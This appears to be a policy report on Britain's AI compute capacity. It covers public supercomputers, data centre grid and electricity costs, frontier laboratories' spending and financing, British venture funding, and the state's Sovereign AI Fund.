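In June 2026 the government announced a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan, meant as much to help British chip designers as to give researchers compute. According to the government's *A decisive shift to power British AI*, £750 million of it will pay for another national AI supercomputer, due in 2030. The machine will join the AIRR and is separate from the Edinburgh supercomputer, which has the same budget. The Roadmap had already set aside £750 million to expand the AIRR from 2027, so much of this money is probably earlier funding that now has a more definite purpose.

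The supercomputer will combine several kinds of chip, and £400 million of its budget is for next-generation ones. £150 million of that was for an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product not yet on sale if it meets an agreed specification. The commitment lets a young chip company show investors that it has a customer. The other £250 million will go on more specialised chips as they mature, as Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* also reports. Outside the supercomputer budget, the plan has £120 million for companies to design and test new chips and £45 million to train engineers.

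Ministers had promised to spend the £150 million in the summer. They announced the contracts on 6 December, with £146.8 million going to three British companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million* (2026). Their hardware will go into the AIRR, but the commitment was for inference chips, which run models that are already trained. The chips could still help a developer indirectly, because reinforcement learning needs a model to make many attempts at a task, and producing those attempts is inference. Moving this work to the new chips would also free time on Isambard-AI.

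Chip designers and model developers have different interests in public supercomputers. A developer in a hurry wants chips that thousands of engineers already know how to use, usually Nvidia's. A government that wants to create a British chip industry has to buy unfamiliar chips, some of which may arrive late or need months of software work. Both aims are reasonable, but money spent on experimental inference chips cannot be spent on training.

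Two days after the contracts, the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026) counted them as "delivered" investment, but described the £750 million supercomputer only as "advancing". It also announced £9.8 million for the AIRR Foundry, a small supercomputer at Durham University where British companies can demonstrate their chips to customers.

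Until 2030, developers who want public compute for training will depend mainly on Isambard-AI, Zenith and whatever cloud time the government buys. Olson reports that the Bristol team wants money for a larger machine in the field opposite Isambard-AI. If ministers signed a contract early in 2027 and the team worked as fast as it did the first time, that machine could open in late 2028.

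## Private data centres and the price of electricity

Britain's commercial data centres can draw about 1.8 gigawatts of electricity, more than 300 times the five megawatts that determined Isambard-AI's size. But most of these data centres run websites, banking systems and office software. Two of the largest AI projects companies announced for Britain in 2025 have also stalled.

### Capacity and owners

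Britain has no regularly updated official source on data centres, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), although the energy department has produced a narrow series. Estimates therefore come from trade databases and building records. *Mapping the UK's data centres build out*, from the trade-policy research centre CITP, counts 348 live sites with about 2.0 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Building's *Cost model* gives 1.8 gigawatts for mid-2026, and Computer Weekly gives 1.6. More than half of this capacity is in London, where the engineering firm Buro Happold (2026) puts operating capacity at about 1 gigawatt.

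*The UK Has 602 Data Centres* (Illingworth, 2026) finds that only the United States has more data centres than the UK. But a small server hall and a large campus each count as one, so the sites' total power is a better measure of computing capacity than their number.

None of these figures separates AI chips from ordinary servers. Epoch AI has estimated from customs records where the world's AI chips end up, and its *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. Britain, France, the Gulf states and all other countries share the remaining 18%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes Britain's part in the largest AI supercomputers as marginal.

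The American sites in Epoch AI's database of frontier data centres hold the equivalent of about 4.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to *UK public-sector AI compute*, an unsigned web page that reuses the data. Nscale, a London company that builds and rents out AI data centres, planned Britain's largest AI supercomputer for Loughton in Essex, with 23,040 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Each GB300 does roughly the work of two and a half H100s in 16-bit training, so the machine would have had about 1.4% of the computing power of those American sites.

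Some published comparisons overstate existing computing capacity. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* puts US capacity at 39.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly ten times the figure above, but that total almost certainly includes sites that companies have only planned.

France and the Gulf have also announced much larger projects than Britain has. Blackman reports in *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* that SoftBank promised €75 billion for AI data centres in France at the 2026 Choose France investment summit. That is nearly three times the $30 billion that Microsoft has promised to invest in Britain by 2028. OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi in 2025, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. France and the Gulf may struggle to finish these projects too, but just one of them could hold far more chips than any AI site now running in Britain.

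Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. CITP likewise finds that a small number of global companies own or control almost all of Britain's data centres.

### Planning and the grid

A data centre developer needs a site, planning permission, a grid connection and a contract for power. The site has to be near a strong part of the electricity network and good fibre-optic cables. A council formally has 13 weeks to decide on a major planning application, or 16 if the project needs an environmental assessment, though objections and appeals can extend this to a year or more.

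The grid connection is usually the slowest part of building a data centre. In February 2026 projects were waiting up to eight years for one, according to WiredGov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026). Ofgem, the energy regulator, reports that the capacity large users had contracted for rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts between November 2024 and June 2025, and that data centres accounted for at least 80 of those gigawatts. The queue for the high-voltage transmission network alone contains 315 data centre projects totalling about 73 gigawatts. Britain's peak electricity demand last year was about 45 gigawatts (Envirotec's *Ofgem proposes grid connection fees to deter speculative data centre projects*, 2026).

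Most of these data centres will never be built. Reserving a place in the connection queue has been cheap, so a developer can apply for several sites and build on whichever connects first. Carbon Brief reports that Ofgem regards about 20 gigawatts of the projects as mature. Network companies still have to plan for the speculative ones, and serious developers have to wait behind them.

In July 2026, Ofgem proposed that large data centres pay a deposit of £237,500 to £712,500 per megawatt when they accept a connection offer. A 100-megawatt project would pay between £24 million and £71 million, which it would get back when the power came on but lose if it dropped out. Developers would also have to show progress on finance and purchasing to keep their place in the queue. The consultation closed in September. Earlier reforms to the queue have brought forward 7.8 gigawatts of projects by an average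 of six years, so the queue can be shortened.

The last item, the power contract, is easier to get but expensive. A developer can buy from an ordinary supplier or agree a long-term price with a wind or solar farm, but a site on the public grid normally pays network charges and levies either way.

### The bill for 100 megawatts

British industry pays some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world, partly because gas-fired power stations often set the wholesale price. France gets most of its electricity from nuclear reactors, and the United States has cheap gas of its own. In the British government's comparison for 2023, which used International Energy Agency data, industrial users paid on average about 26p a kilowatt-hour in Britain, 18p in France and 6.5p in the United States. Prices have changed since, and a very large data centre would negotiate its own rate.

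A site that draws 100 megawatts all year uses

100,000 kW × 8,760 hours = 876 million kWh

Each penny on the price therefore adds £8.8 million to the annual bill.

Nscale planned to fit its 23,040 chips at Loughton into 50 megawatts, so a 100-megawatt site would hold about 46,000. At an assumed $50,000 each, including their share of the servers and networking, they would cost $2.3 billion, or £1.7 billion. Ofgem says its proposed fee is equivalent to 2.5–7.5% of the average cost of a project, which implies a cost of about £9.5 million per megawatt. That probably covers the building and its electrical equipment but not the chips. The table spreads the cost of the chips over five years and the cost of the building over twenty, and leaves out interest and staff.

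| Annual cost of a 100 MW site | Britain | France | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | £228 million | £158 million | £57 million |
| Chips | £339 million | £339 million | £339 million |
| Building | £48 million | £48 million | £48 million |
| Total | £615 million | £545 million | £444 million |

The chips cost more than the electricity in all three countries, but the British site still costs about 13% more to run than the French one and 38% more than the American one. Over five years, it costs about £855 million more than the American site, which is half the price of the chips. A company that could connect to the grid on the same day in Essex or Texas would have a strong reason to choose Texas.

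But the company usually can't connect to the grid on the same day. At $3 per GPU hour, the rate assumed earlier for an H100, the 46,000 chips would earn about £890 million in a year. A one-year wait for a grid connection would therefore cost the company about as much in lost revenue as the extra it would pay for British rather than American electricity over five years. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* similarly concludes, from its own model of data centre returns, that the time it takes to get power matters most and that energy prices and tax incentives are secondary.

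Delay also leaves a site behind its competitors. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, it grows more than fivefold in two years.

### AI Growth Zones

The government's main answer to these delays is the AI Growth Zone, an area where it offers developers faster planning decisions and help with a grid connection. By January 2026 ministers had named zones at Culham in Oxfordshire, in North East England, in North and South Wales, and in Lanarkshire in Scotland. Each is meant to offer at least 500 megawatts, and one should pass a gigawatt by 2030, according to RCR Wireless' *UK sets 6 GW target for AI-capable DC capacity by 2030*.

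The zones also offer cheaper power in places where Britain has more wind generation than its cables can carry south. The discount, planned to start in April 2027, is worth up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland and less in northern England. It would save a 100-megawatt site at most £21 million a year. In the example above, that is less than a third of the gap with France and about an eighth of the gap with the United States. Priority on the grid could be worth much more, but the rules were still unsettled in the summer of 2026. A&O Shearman's *Connecting data centres to the power grid* lists a March consultation on prioritising strategic users as one step towards those rules.

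Councils in England's zones are also set to keep all the growth in their business rates for 25 years (EconoTimes' *UK AI Taskforce Seeks Business-Rate Incentives for Data Center Hosts*, 2026). This gives them a reason to approve projects, though campaigners warn that national services could bear the cost.

Ministers have announced much more for the zones than developers have built. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* used a freedom of information request to examine the £20 billion that the North East zone was supposed to attract. The technology department replied that this was an estimate of the further investment needed to use the site's electricity supply, so no company had committed the money. According to EuropeanPowell's *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026), ten large data centres in the region had received planning permission six months before the area became a zone, and developers planned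 no others. EuropeanPowell is a critic of the programme and advised on *Zoned Out*, but the department's answer is difficult to dismiss.

In August 2026 the government announced £300 million of investment in Lanarkshire and a Scottish base for Dell, with support for more than 3,400 jobs (Cabinet Office, *Lanarkshire AI Growth Zone secures £300 million investment*, 2026). At the costs in the example above, £300 million would pay for the buildings and chips for about 11 megawatts of capacity.

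The zones are supposed to help Britain reach 6 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity by 2030, which HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) calls necessary to protect the national interest. Computer Weekly expects all British data centres together to reach only 4.9 gigawatts by then. A more optimistic analysis for the government, reported by Building, forecasts growth of 3.3 to 6.3 gigawatts. But because the target covers AI alone, Britain would need growth near the top of that range, with nearly all of it going to AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* warned in 2025 that the country would probably miss the target at its current pace. Ministers still support the building programme, and in November 2026 the growth minister called data centres "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*).

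### Promised and running

| Project | What the companies announced | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate UK, North East England | 8,000 chips, later up to 31,000 | On hold since April |
| Nscale, Loughton | 23,040 chips in 50 MW, with room for 90 MW | No large grid connection until the 2030s, no named customer |
| Nebius, several sites | About £1.7 billion, 65 MW in 2027 | First chips running since November 2025 |

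In September 2025, OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale announced Stargate UK, the British part of OpenAI's worldwide data centre programme. OpenAI paused the project in April 2026 and said it would resume when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) identifies the regulation as Britain's copyright rules for AI.

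Electricity prices alone are a weak explanation for the pause, because they were already high in Britain when OpenAI announced the project seven months earlier. The company was also cutting its spending plans before a stock market listing, and Computer Weekly's *OpenAI 'pauses' Stargate UK* suggests that wider uncertainties may have driven the decision. The plans may not have been far advanced either, as the Guardian later found that OpenAI had apparently not visited a key site before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

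The grid is the main obstacle at Loughton. Nscale expected power by the end of 2026, and Microsoft was going to fund the supercomputer and use it for its Azure cloud service. Microsoft withdrew after Nscale learned that the connection would not come until the 2030s (Ingham, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*, 2026). UK Power Networks, which runs the local grid, would not discuss the site. It told The Register that many data centres can connect to its network but must wait for work on the national transmission network, which it does not own (Slashdot, *Microsoft Abandons UK AI Supercomputer As Grid Struggles to Keep Up*, 2026). Nscale says it will still build at Loughton and is looking for other sources of power. At 90 megawatts, the site would use as much electricity in a year as about 315,000 homes (Euronews, *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until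 2030s*, 2026).

Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, is the exception because paying customers already use its chips. It plans three more British sites. With as many chips per megawatt as Loughton, its 65 megawatts would power about 30,000 chips, which would be newer than Isambard-AI's and over five times as numerous.

In the same week of June 2026, the American chip designer AMD promised £2 billion over five years. Blackman describes this as a commitment to chip supply, and AMD's British projects include Zenith, so the pledge should not be counted with Nebius's as data centre investment. BT has an even smaller part in Blackman's account, as one of the companies helping Cosine to design its coding model.

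If Stargate UK, Loughton and Nebius's sites all reached their full announced size, they would need roughly 220 megawatts, less than 4% of the government's 2030 target.

### Who gets to use the chips

A data centre in Britain does not necessarily give British model companies more compute. If the Loughton data centre had opened on time, Microsoft would have controlled its chips, and a London laboratory could have rented them only through Azure, like any other customer.

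The same problem arises when the owner is British. Nscale has agreements with Microsoft worth $44 billion that run until 2033, and the two are still building together in Norway, Portugal and the United States. Nscale lost $1 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6 million, so it can hardly turn down a customer of that size to keep chips for a start-up. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between hosting a facility and hosting its owner's headquarters, and concludes that neither alone gives a government control. Its extreme case is Switzerland, whose companies hold nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain while the country itself hosts only one.

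Britain does gain something from hosting the machines. They are subject to British law, and the Treasury argues that they would give the country more options if compute became scarce worldwide. Some hospitals, banks and defence contractors also want their data to stay in the country. Local capacity can also serve British developers such as Prima Mente, which already uses Nebius's chips.

A developer can train a model almost anywhere, because it only has to send data and instructions to the site and collect the finished model. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, reportedly asked European data centres about renting Nvidia chips, mainly to run its models but also to train them (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*). A well-funded London company such as Ineffable Intelligence can rent chips abroad from a cloud provider much more easily than Moonshot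 can.

It would often save money by doing so. In the 100-megawatt example, each chip uses about 2.2 kilowatts, including cooling, so the electricity to run it for an hour costs 42p more in Britain than in the United States. That difference is nearly a fifth of a $3 hourly rental price.

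## What a frontier laboratory costs and who can pay

A British company can avoid Britain's electricity prices by renting chips abroad, but it still has to raise the money to rent them. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026. It spent $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

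### Where the money goes

Anthropic's accounts, which it had to publish in the autumn of 2026 because it was about to sell shares to the public, are the best guide so far to what a frontier developer spends. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion and operating expenses of $17.5 billion for that quarter. Compute and infrastructure accounted for $9.9 billion of the expenses, according to the investor-research site Sacra.

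Anthropic blamed the quarter's loss mainly on $5.0 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year ones, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). About $5.7 billion remains for staff, marketing and everything else. A new laboratory would probably have to buy most of its compute at the higher short-term prices, since few suppliers would accept a multi-year commitment from a company with no revenue.

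Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). The rest went on research and development, of which the final training run is usually a small part. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on research compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released. For two of them, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, the spending figures come from stock-market filings.

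| Developer and period | Compute for research and training | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |

Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, Epoch AI estimates from press reports. This included $4.1 billion for research and training compute, $2.7 billion for running the models for customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and all other costs. If Anthropic's final training runs took the same share of research compute as OpenAI's, they cost about $400 million. On that estimate, a founder who raised only enough for the final runs would have about 4% of what Anthropic spent that year.

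A follower can skip some experiments by reading what the leaders publish, studying their models or training on their output. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, which may help explain why MiniMax spent a larger share on final runs. Z.ai does not fit the pattern, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to support a firm conclusion. Still, a few hundred million dollars a year, which several London companies could afford, was evidently enough to run a laboratory that released competent models some way behind the frontier.

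### How much investors have to provide

Customers now cover nearly all of Anthropic's costs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion. The $10 billion difference is roughly how much more it had spent than earned since it was founded in 2021. A company starting now would probably need much more than $10 billion, because Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and the established laboratories already have the customers.

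OpenAI has relied far more on investors. In 2025 it had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to leaked accounts described in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Its operating loss of $20.9 billion was nearly as much as all British companies together raised by selling shares that year.

Mistral, the cheaper example, had raised about €2.8 billion (£2.4 billion) by September 2025, through four main funding rounds of shares and loans over a little more than two years. That paid for a European company with its own foundation models, but not for one at the frontier.

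On 19 November 2026 Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion. The Associated Press called it the largest initial public offering on record (*Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). The company can put the money toward the roughly $895 billion it has committed to spend over the next two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure.

Lenders also pay for much of the hardware. A one-gigawatt AI data centre needs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and few laboratories could buy one outright. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) explains how Anthropic avoided doing so:

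1. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company set up for the purpose.
2. That company buys Google's AI chips, enough to draw more than a gigawatt, and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover money from the chips, and Broadcom, which supplies them, covers much of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

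The lenders charge 5.75% on most of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the unsupported debt. A similar arrangement supported by Google raised another $15.2 billion for data centres. Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annual revenue when it announced the programme, so Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to limit the leading laboratories soon.

That conclusion does not apply to a British start-up with no sales, because it cannot offer lenders a credible stream of payments. Broadcom and Google, unlike a pension fund, also profit when Anthropic uses more chips, which gives them another reason to take the risk. Microsoft was in the same position with OpenAI, in which it holds a large stake, and received close to half of everything OpenAI spent in 2025. Britain has no company that sells AI chips or cloud computing on this scale, so a British laboratory seeking such a backer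 would almost certainly have to find one in America.

### How a British start-up raises money

A start-up usually sells shares in a series of rounds, each meant to pay for enough progress to justify a higher share price in the next. Seed money pays for a prototype, Series A and B rounds pay for a product and its first sales, and later rounds, known as growth capital, pay for expansion. At each stage the company generally needs investors with larger funds. UK Private Capital's *Venture Capital in the UK* (2026), a report from the industry's trade body, puts a typical seed fund at £10 million to £100 million and a later-stage fund at £300 million or more, spread over eight to 20 companies.

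A £300 million fund that backs 15 companies has an average of £20 million for each. At £20 million each, about 40 such funds could fill Ineffable Intelligence's $1.1 billion seed round. That round equalled about two-fifths of the £2 billion that 42 British venture funds raised in 2025.

The state-owned British Business Bank's *Small Business Equity Tracker 2026* reports that smaller AI companies in Britain raised a record £5.4 billion in 2025, or about £10 million a deal. This was 44% of all equity investment in smaller businesses. In 2024 the average AI deal was £8.3 million, and the average at the growth stage was £36.3 million, according to Finance Connect. At $3 per GPU hour, £36.3 million buys about 16 million hours, a third of what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. That would pay for some serious experiments, but it is far too little for a frontier developer.

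American companies raised $339.4 billion in venture deals in 2025, according to Founder Reports' *Business Funding Statistics*. British companies of all sizes raised £17.0 billion, or about $23 billion. The American economy is nearly eight times as large as the British one, so American companies raised about twice as much relative to the size of the economy. But half of the American money went into 0.05% of the deals. Without those deals, the two countries' companies would have raised about the same amount relative to the size of their economies. This comparison is approximate because the totals come from databases that use different definitions. The Bank's own comparison, for 2023 to 2025, finds a British shortfall of 32% after adjusting for the size of the economy, and also attributes part of the gap to outsized American AI deals.

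Britain's funding shortage is therefore greatest in the multi-billion-dollar rounds that a frontier laboratory needs. Foreign investors are already important in much smaller rounds. In 2025 more than three-quarters of British deals above £50 million had at least one overseas investor, and those deals accounted for 85% of the money raised in deals above that threshold. These figures overstate foreign dominance because they count the full value of a round even if it had nine British investors and one American. They also do not show which investor led each round by setting the price and negotiating the terms.

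### Why British money runs out

Pension funds are the most popular explanation. British defined contribution schemes, in which a worker's pension depends on how the investments perform, hold £249 billion, but hardly any of it is in private companies. Employers tend to choose a scheme on price, and the law caps the annual charge on its default fund at 0.75%, excluding some performance fees. A venture fund typically charges about 2% a year plus a fifth of the profits. Savers can also move their money at short notice, while a stake in a start-up may be impossible to sell for ten years. According to a question at a UK Parliament committee hearing, the British Business Bank has told MPs that risk aversion among institutional investors is the main reason companies fail to grow large.

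UK Private Capital argues that pension funds are missing out. It reports that British-managed venture funds returned 13.3% a year over the ten years to 2024, compared with 6.2% for the FTSE All-Share index of British companies. But pension funds can also buy foreign shares, and a low-fee fund tracking the world's stock markets returned about 12% a year to a British investor over the same period. Part of the venture return is also based on estimated values for investments that the funds have not yet sold. It was reasonable for trustees to decide that an extra percentage point was not worth the risk and trouble.

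Small pension commitments lead to small venture funds, which encourage early sales. A typical fund has to return its investors' money after about ten years, and British venture investors who sold in 2025 had held their stakes for seven years on average. If a company needs another £200 million at that point and its backers cannot supply it, a foreign buyer's offer is attractive. Graphcore's sale to SoftBank fits this account, but DeepMind's sale to Google does not, because Google bought it after only three years and its founders had other rich bidders.

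London's stock market is a weaker explanation. Companies raised about £2 billion by listing there in 2025, about a thirtieth of what Anthropic raised in New York in a day. An investor who expects a poor price in London may prefer to sell the company sooner. But a laboratory lists late in its growth, and a British company can list in New York while keeping its head office at home, as Arm did. Britain has no frontier company waiting to list, so London's weak market cannot have been the main obstacle.

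The large London funding rounds of 2026 are a good test of these explanations, because they went ahead before anyone had fixed pensions or the stock market. Wayve, which makes software for self-driving cars, raised $1.2 billion in February. Three deals supplied about £3 billion of the £4.6 billion that British companies raised in the first quarter. American venture firms led Ineffable Intelligence's round, but Balderton, a London firm, co-led Wayve's, and the British Business Bank took part. Ben Blume, a partner at the London venture firm Atomico, says in UK Private Capital's report that there is "plenty of money available to the best UK companies", though it comes mostly through American managers.

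Less famous founders found it harder to raise money. Investment in smaller businesses fell by 43% in the same quarter, and the number of seed deals had already fallen by 27% in 2025. David Silver could raise $1.1 billion on his reputation, but a good engineer unknown to investors in California probably could not, and might have raised more with more investors nearby.

The funding rounds of 2026 are also poor evidence about earlier years, when today's leading companies were getting started. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021, in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, who had also backed DeepMind, and another $580 million in 2022. No British laboratory raised comparable sums for general-purpose language models in those years. The shortage of British capital may well have mattered then, even though a founder with Silver's record can now overcome it.

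### What foreign investors get

The investor that leads a large round usually asks for a seat on the board and a special class of shares. The shares normally give the investor a right to be repaid before the founders if someone buys the company cheaply, and vetoes over issuing more shares or selling the business. Under British company law, shareholders with more than half the votes can appoint and remove directors, and those with more than a quarter can block changes to the company's constitution.

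Suppose that a company sells new shares worth 20% of the enlarged total in each round. After n rounds the founders and staff hold

0.8ⁿ

of it, which is 51% after three rounds and 41% after four. If all the new investors are foreign, the fourth round ends British majority ownership. But if British investors bought just one in six of the new shares each time, British holders would still have a narrow majority after four rounds. For a company that raised as much as Mistral, that would cost them about £400 million. For the $141 billion that Anthropic raised, it would cost about £17 billion, which is what all British companies raised in 2025.

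A company can also separate voting control from investment. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single share, held by a company belonging to the seven co-founders, that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters but no right to profits. A trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors. Most holders of non-voting shares are business partners. With similar rules, a British company could raise most of its money in America and keep its top decisions in London, but only if investors wanted its shares badly enough to accept these rules, and most start-ups lack that bargaining power.

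Some American investors prefer a British start-up to have an American parent company, usually one registered in Delaware, whose law they know. The start-up's shareholders swap their shares for shares in the new parent. The board that can sell the company or its models is then subject to American law, even if the researchers stay in Britain. Managers sometimes move to the United States later to be near customers and investors.

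Companies with foreign investors can stay in Britain, as DeepMind did in London despite its Californian backers. The British Business Bank told a House of Lords inquiry, in *Written evidence (ACT0027)*, that firms with substantial British ownership are more likely to remain. That is plausible, but companies that sell mainly in Britain are also more likely to attract British investors, and they have less reason to leave anyway. The Lords committee warned in February 2025 that Britain was becoming an "incubator economy" for other countries.

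### Pension reform and tax reliefs

In the Mansion House Compact of 2023, 11 of the largest workplace pension providers agreed to put at least 5% of their default funds into unlisted companies by 2030. The 17 signatories of the 2025 Mansion House Accord promised to put 10% of their default funds into private markets by 2030, with half of that in Britain. Private markets include property and infrastructure as well as start-ups, so a provider could meet the 10% target without backing an AI company. The Pension Schemes Act lets ministers compel the signatories to invest under certain conditions.

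Progress on the Compact has been slow. By February 2025, pension providers had put only 0.6% of default funds into unlisted companies, according to the insurers' trade body. UK Private Capital surveyed 83 venture and growth investors in April and May 2026 and found only two legally binding commitments to venture funds. Six firms were in negotiations, and 76% felt they had been unable to engage meaningfully with the providers. These firms want the money and may be impatient, but two commitments in almost three years is very few.

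Even if the reform fully succeeded, it would provide little money compared with what a frontier laboratory spends. Five per cent of £249 billion is about £12.5 billion, which the pension funds would invest over several years, across many industries and partly abroad. Anthropic's operating expenses were slightly higher than that in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The reform could still give British funds enough to buy meaningful stakes in companies such as Wayve, and one share in six is a more realistic aim than paying for a whole laboratory. France's Tibi scheme, which accredits funds for large investors to back, has had quicker results. It has attracted €12 billion to €13 billion in commitments since 2020, and UK Private Capital wants a British version.

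Tax reliefs help companies at a much earlier stage. Under the Enterprise Investment Scheme (EIS), people who buy new shares in a small company can take 30% of the cost off their income tax bill. Since the government raised the limits in 2026, a research-intensive company can raise up to £20 million a year through the EIS and similar schemes, and up to £40 million over its lifetime. At $3 per GPU hour, £20 million buys about nine million hours, enough for two training runs of the 70-billion-parameter model from the first section. But a company can have no more than £30 million of assets before it raises the money, so one that buys its own chips soon becomes too big to qualify.

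The government also cut the income tax relief for people who invest in venture capital trusts, which are listed funds that back small companies, from 30% to 20% of the amount invested. UK Private Capital expects these trusts to raise much less as a result. The Enterprise Management Incentives scheme for staff share options is now open to companies with up to 500 employees, twice the old limit, and each company can grant up to £6 million of options in total. Ministers have also made listing in London slightly more attractive by exempting shares in newly listed companies from stamp duty for three years.

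The trade body also wants a tax relief that would let founders and early staff defer capital gains tax if they reinvest the proceeds of a sale in British companies. Founders who have sold a company understand the risks better than most pension trustees, and some have a lot to invest. The $136 million that Hassabis received for DeepMind was roughly twice what the average British venture fund raised in 2025.

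## The state as an investor in AI companies

Since April 2026 the British government has been buying shares in AI companies it selects through the £500 million Sovereign AI Fund, whereas pension reform and tax reliefs leave private investors to choose which companies to back. A typical stake costs between £1 million and £10 million, so the fund can help a company with ten employees much more than one that wants to train a frontier model.

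### From the action plan to the fund

The fund began as a recommendation in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology investor Matt Clifford wrote for the government in January 2025. Clifford argued that Britain needed national champions at the frontier of AI, and proposed a unit called UK Sovereign AI to work with private companies to create them. Ministers accepted the proposal and later set aside up to £500 million for it. In March 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that owning shares would give Britain a stake in important technologies and protect people from future economic shocks, according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes parliamentary records. A fund of this size could protect many people only if one of its companies became enormous.

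The fund launched on 16 April 2026 with a narrower aim than Clifford's. Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) describes a "sovereign edge" strategy of concentrating on fields where British companies are already strong. The fund started with five: efficient computing, new kinds of model, medicine, scientific discovery, and safety and testing. The October Budget added AI for industry and physical machines. For models, the fund looks for new designs and training methods that "don't require hyperscaler budgets" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies), so it aims to back cheaper ways to make powerful models rather than pay for a British equivalent of Gemini.

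### What the fund offers

The best current figure for the size of the fund's investments is £1 million to £10 million, which DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* describes as typical, while allowing for exceptions. The text of the fund's website and the strategy also put the maximum at £10 million. Most investments are between £5 million and £10 million, according to Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026). Boardwave (2026), a network of software executives, reported a ceiling of £20 million just after the launch, and the summary that the fund's website supplies to search engines still gives a range of £1 million to £20 million.

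A company can also get up to one million free GPU hours on the AIRR, worth about £2.3 million at $3 an hour. Officials promise to decide on visas for the company's staff within one working day, and the fund pays for the first ten visas for research and development hires. The fund also helps companies find public data, deal with regulators and sell to government, and offers grants and contracts of up to £10 million. Boardwave reported that the government opened an £80 million procurement round at the launch, with contracts of up to £5 million over one to two years.

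The UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* puts the fund's support for research and development at £282 million. If that comes out of the £500 million, at most £218 million is left for shares, enough for about 22 stakes of £10 million each.

### Who decides and what the state gets

Ministers set the fund's mission, budget and appetite for risk, but they don't normally choose the companies. According to Narayan's account, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026), an investment committee chaired by the managing partner, Suzanne Ashman, decides on the vast majority of deals. Exceptional cases can go to the board of British Technology Investments, the government-owned company that makes the investments. The committee reports to that board every month, and also to a strategy board that oversees the whole programme.

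Several of the people running the fund come from venture capital. James Wise, its chair, is a partner at Balderton, and Joséphine Kant, one of its senior investors, used to work at Y Combinator, an American start-up investor. They know how to judge a young company and whom to call when it needs more money, but their backgrounds also make conflicts of interest likely. Ashman's appointment prompted a parliamentary question about political connections. Narayan replied that Ashman was chosen from more than 60 candidates in a five-stage civil service competition, that ministers had no part in it, and that she stays out of decisions that affect her own interests.

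The state buys its shares on market terms, alongside private investors, and hopes to make a profit. Boardwave compares the taxpayer to a limited partner, who puts money into a venture fund and lets its managers choose the companies.

Some of the companies that received only compute gave the fund a right of first refusal on future investments. This right normally lets the holder buy shares in a later round, on the terms agreed with other investors, before the company sells them elsewhere. The state can therefore invest if the free compute helps the company succeed. But the right does not let the state stop a foreign takeover, and the terms announced at the launch did not give it a veto over one or require companies to keep their head offices in Britain.

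### The portfolio

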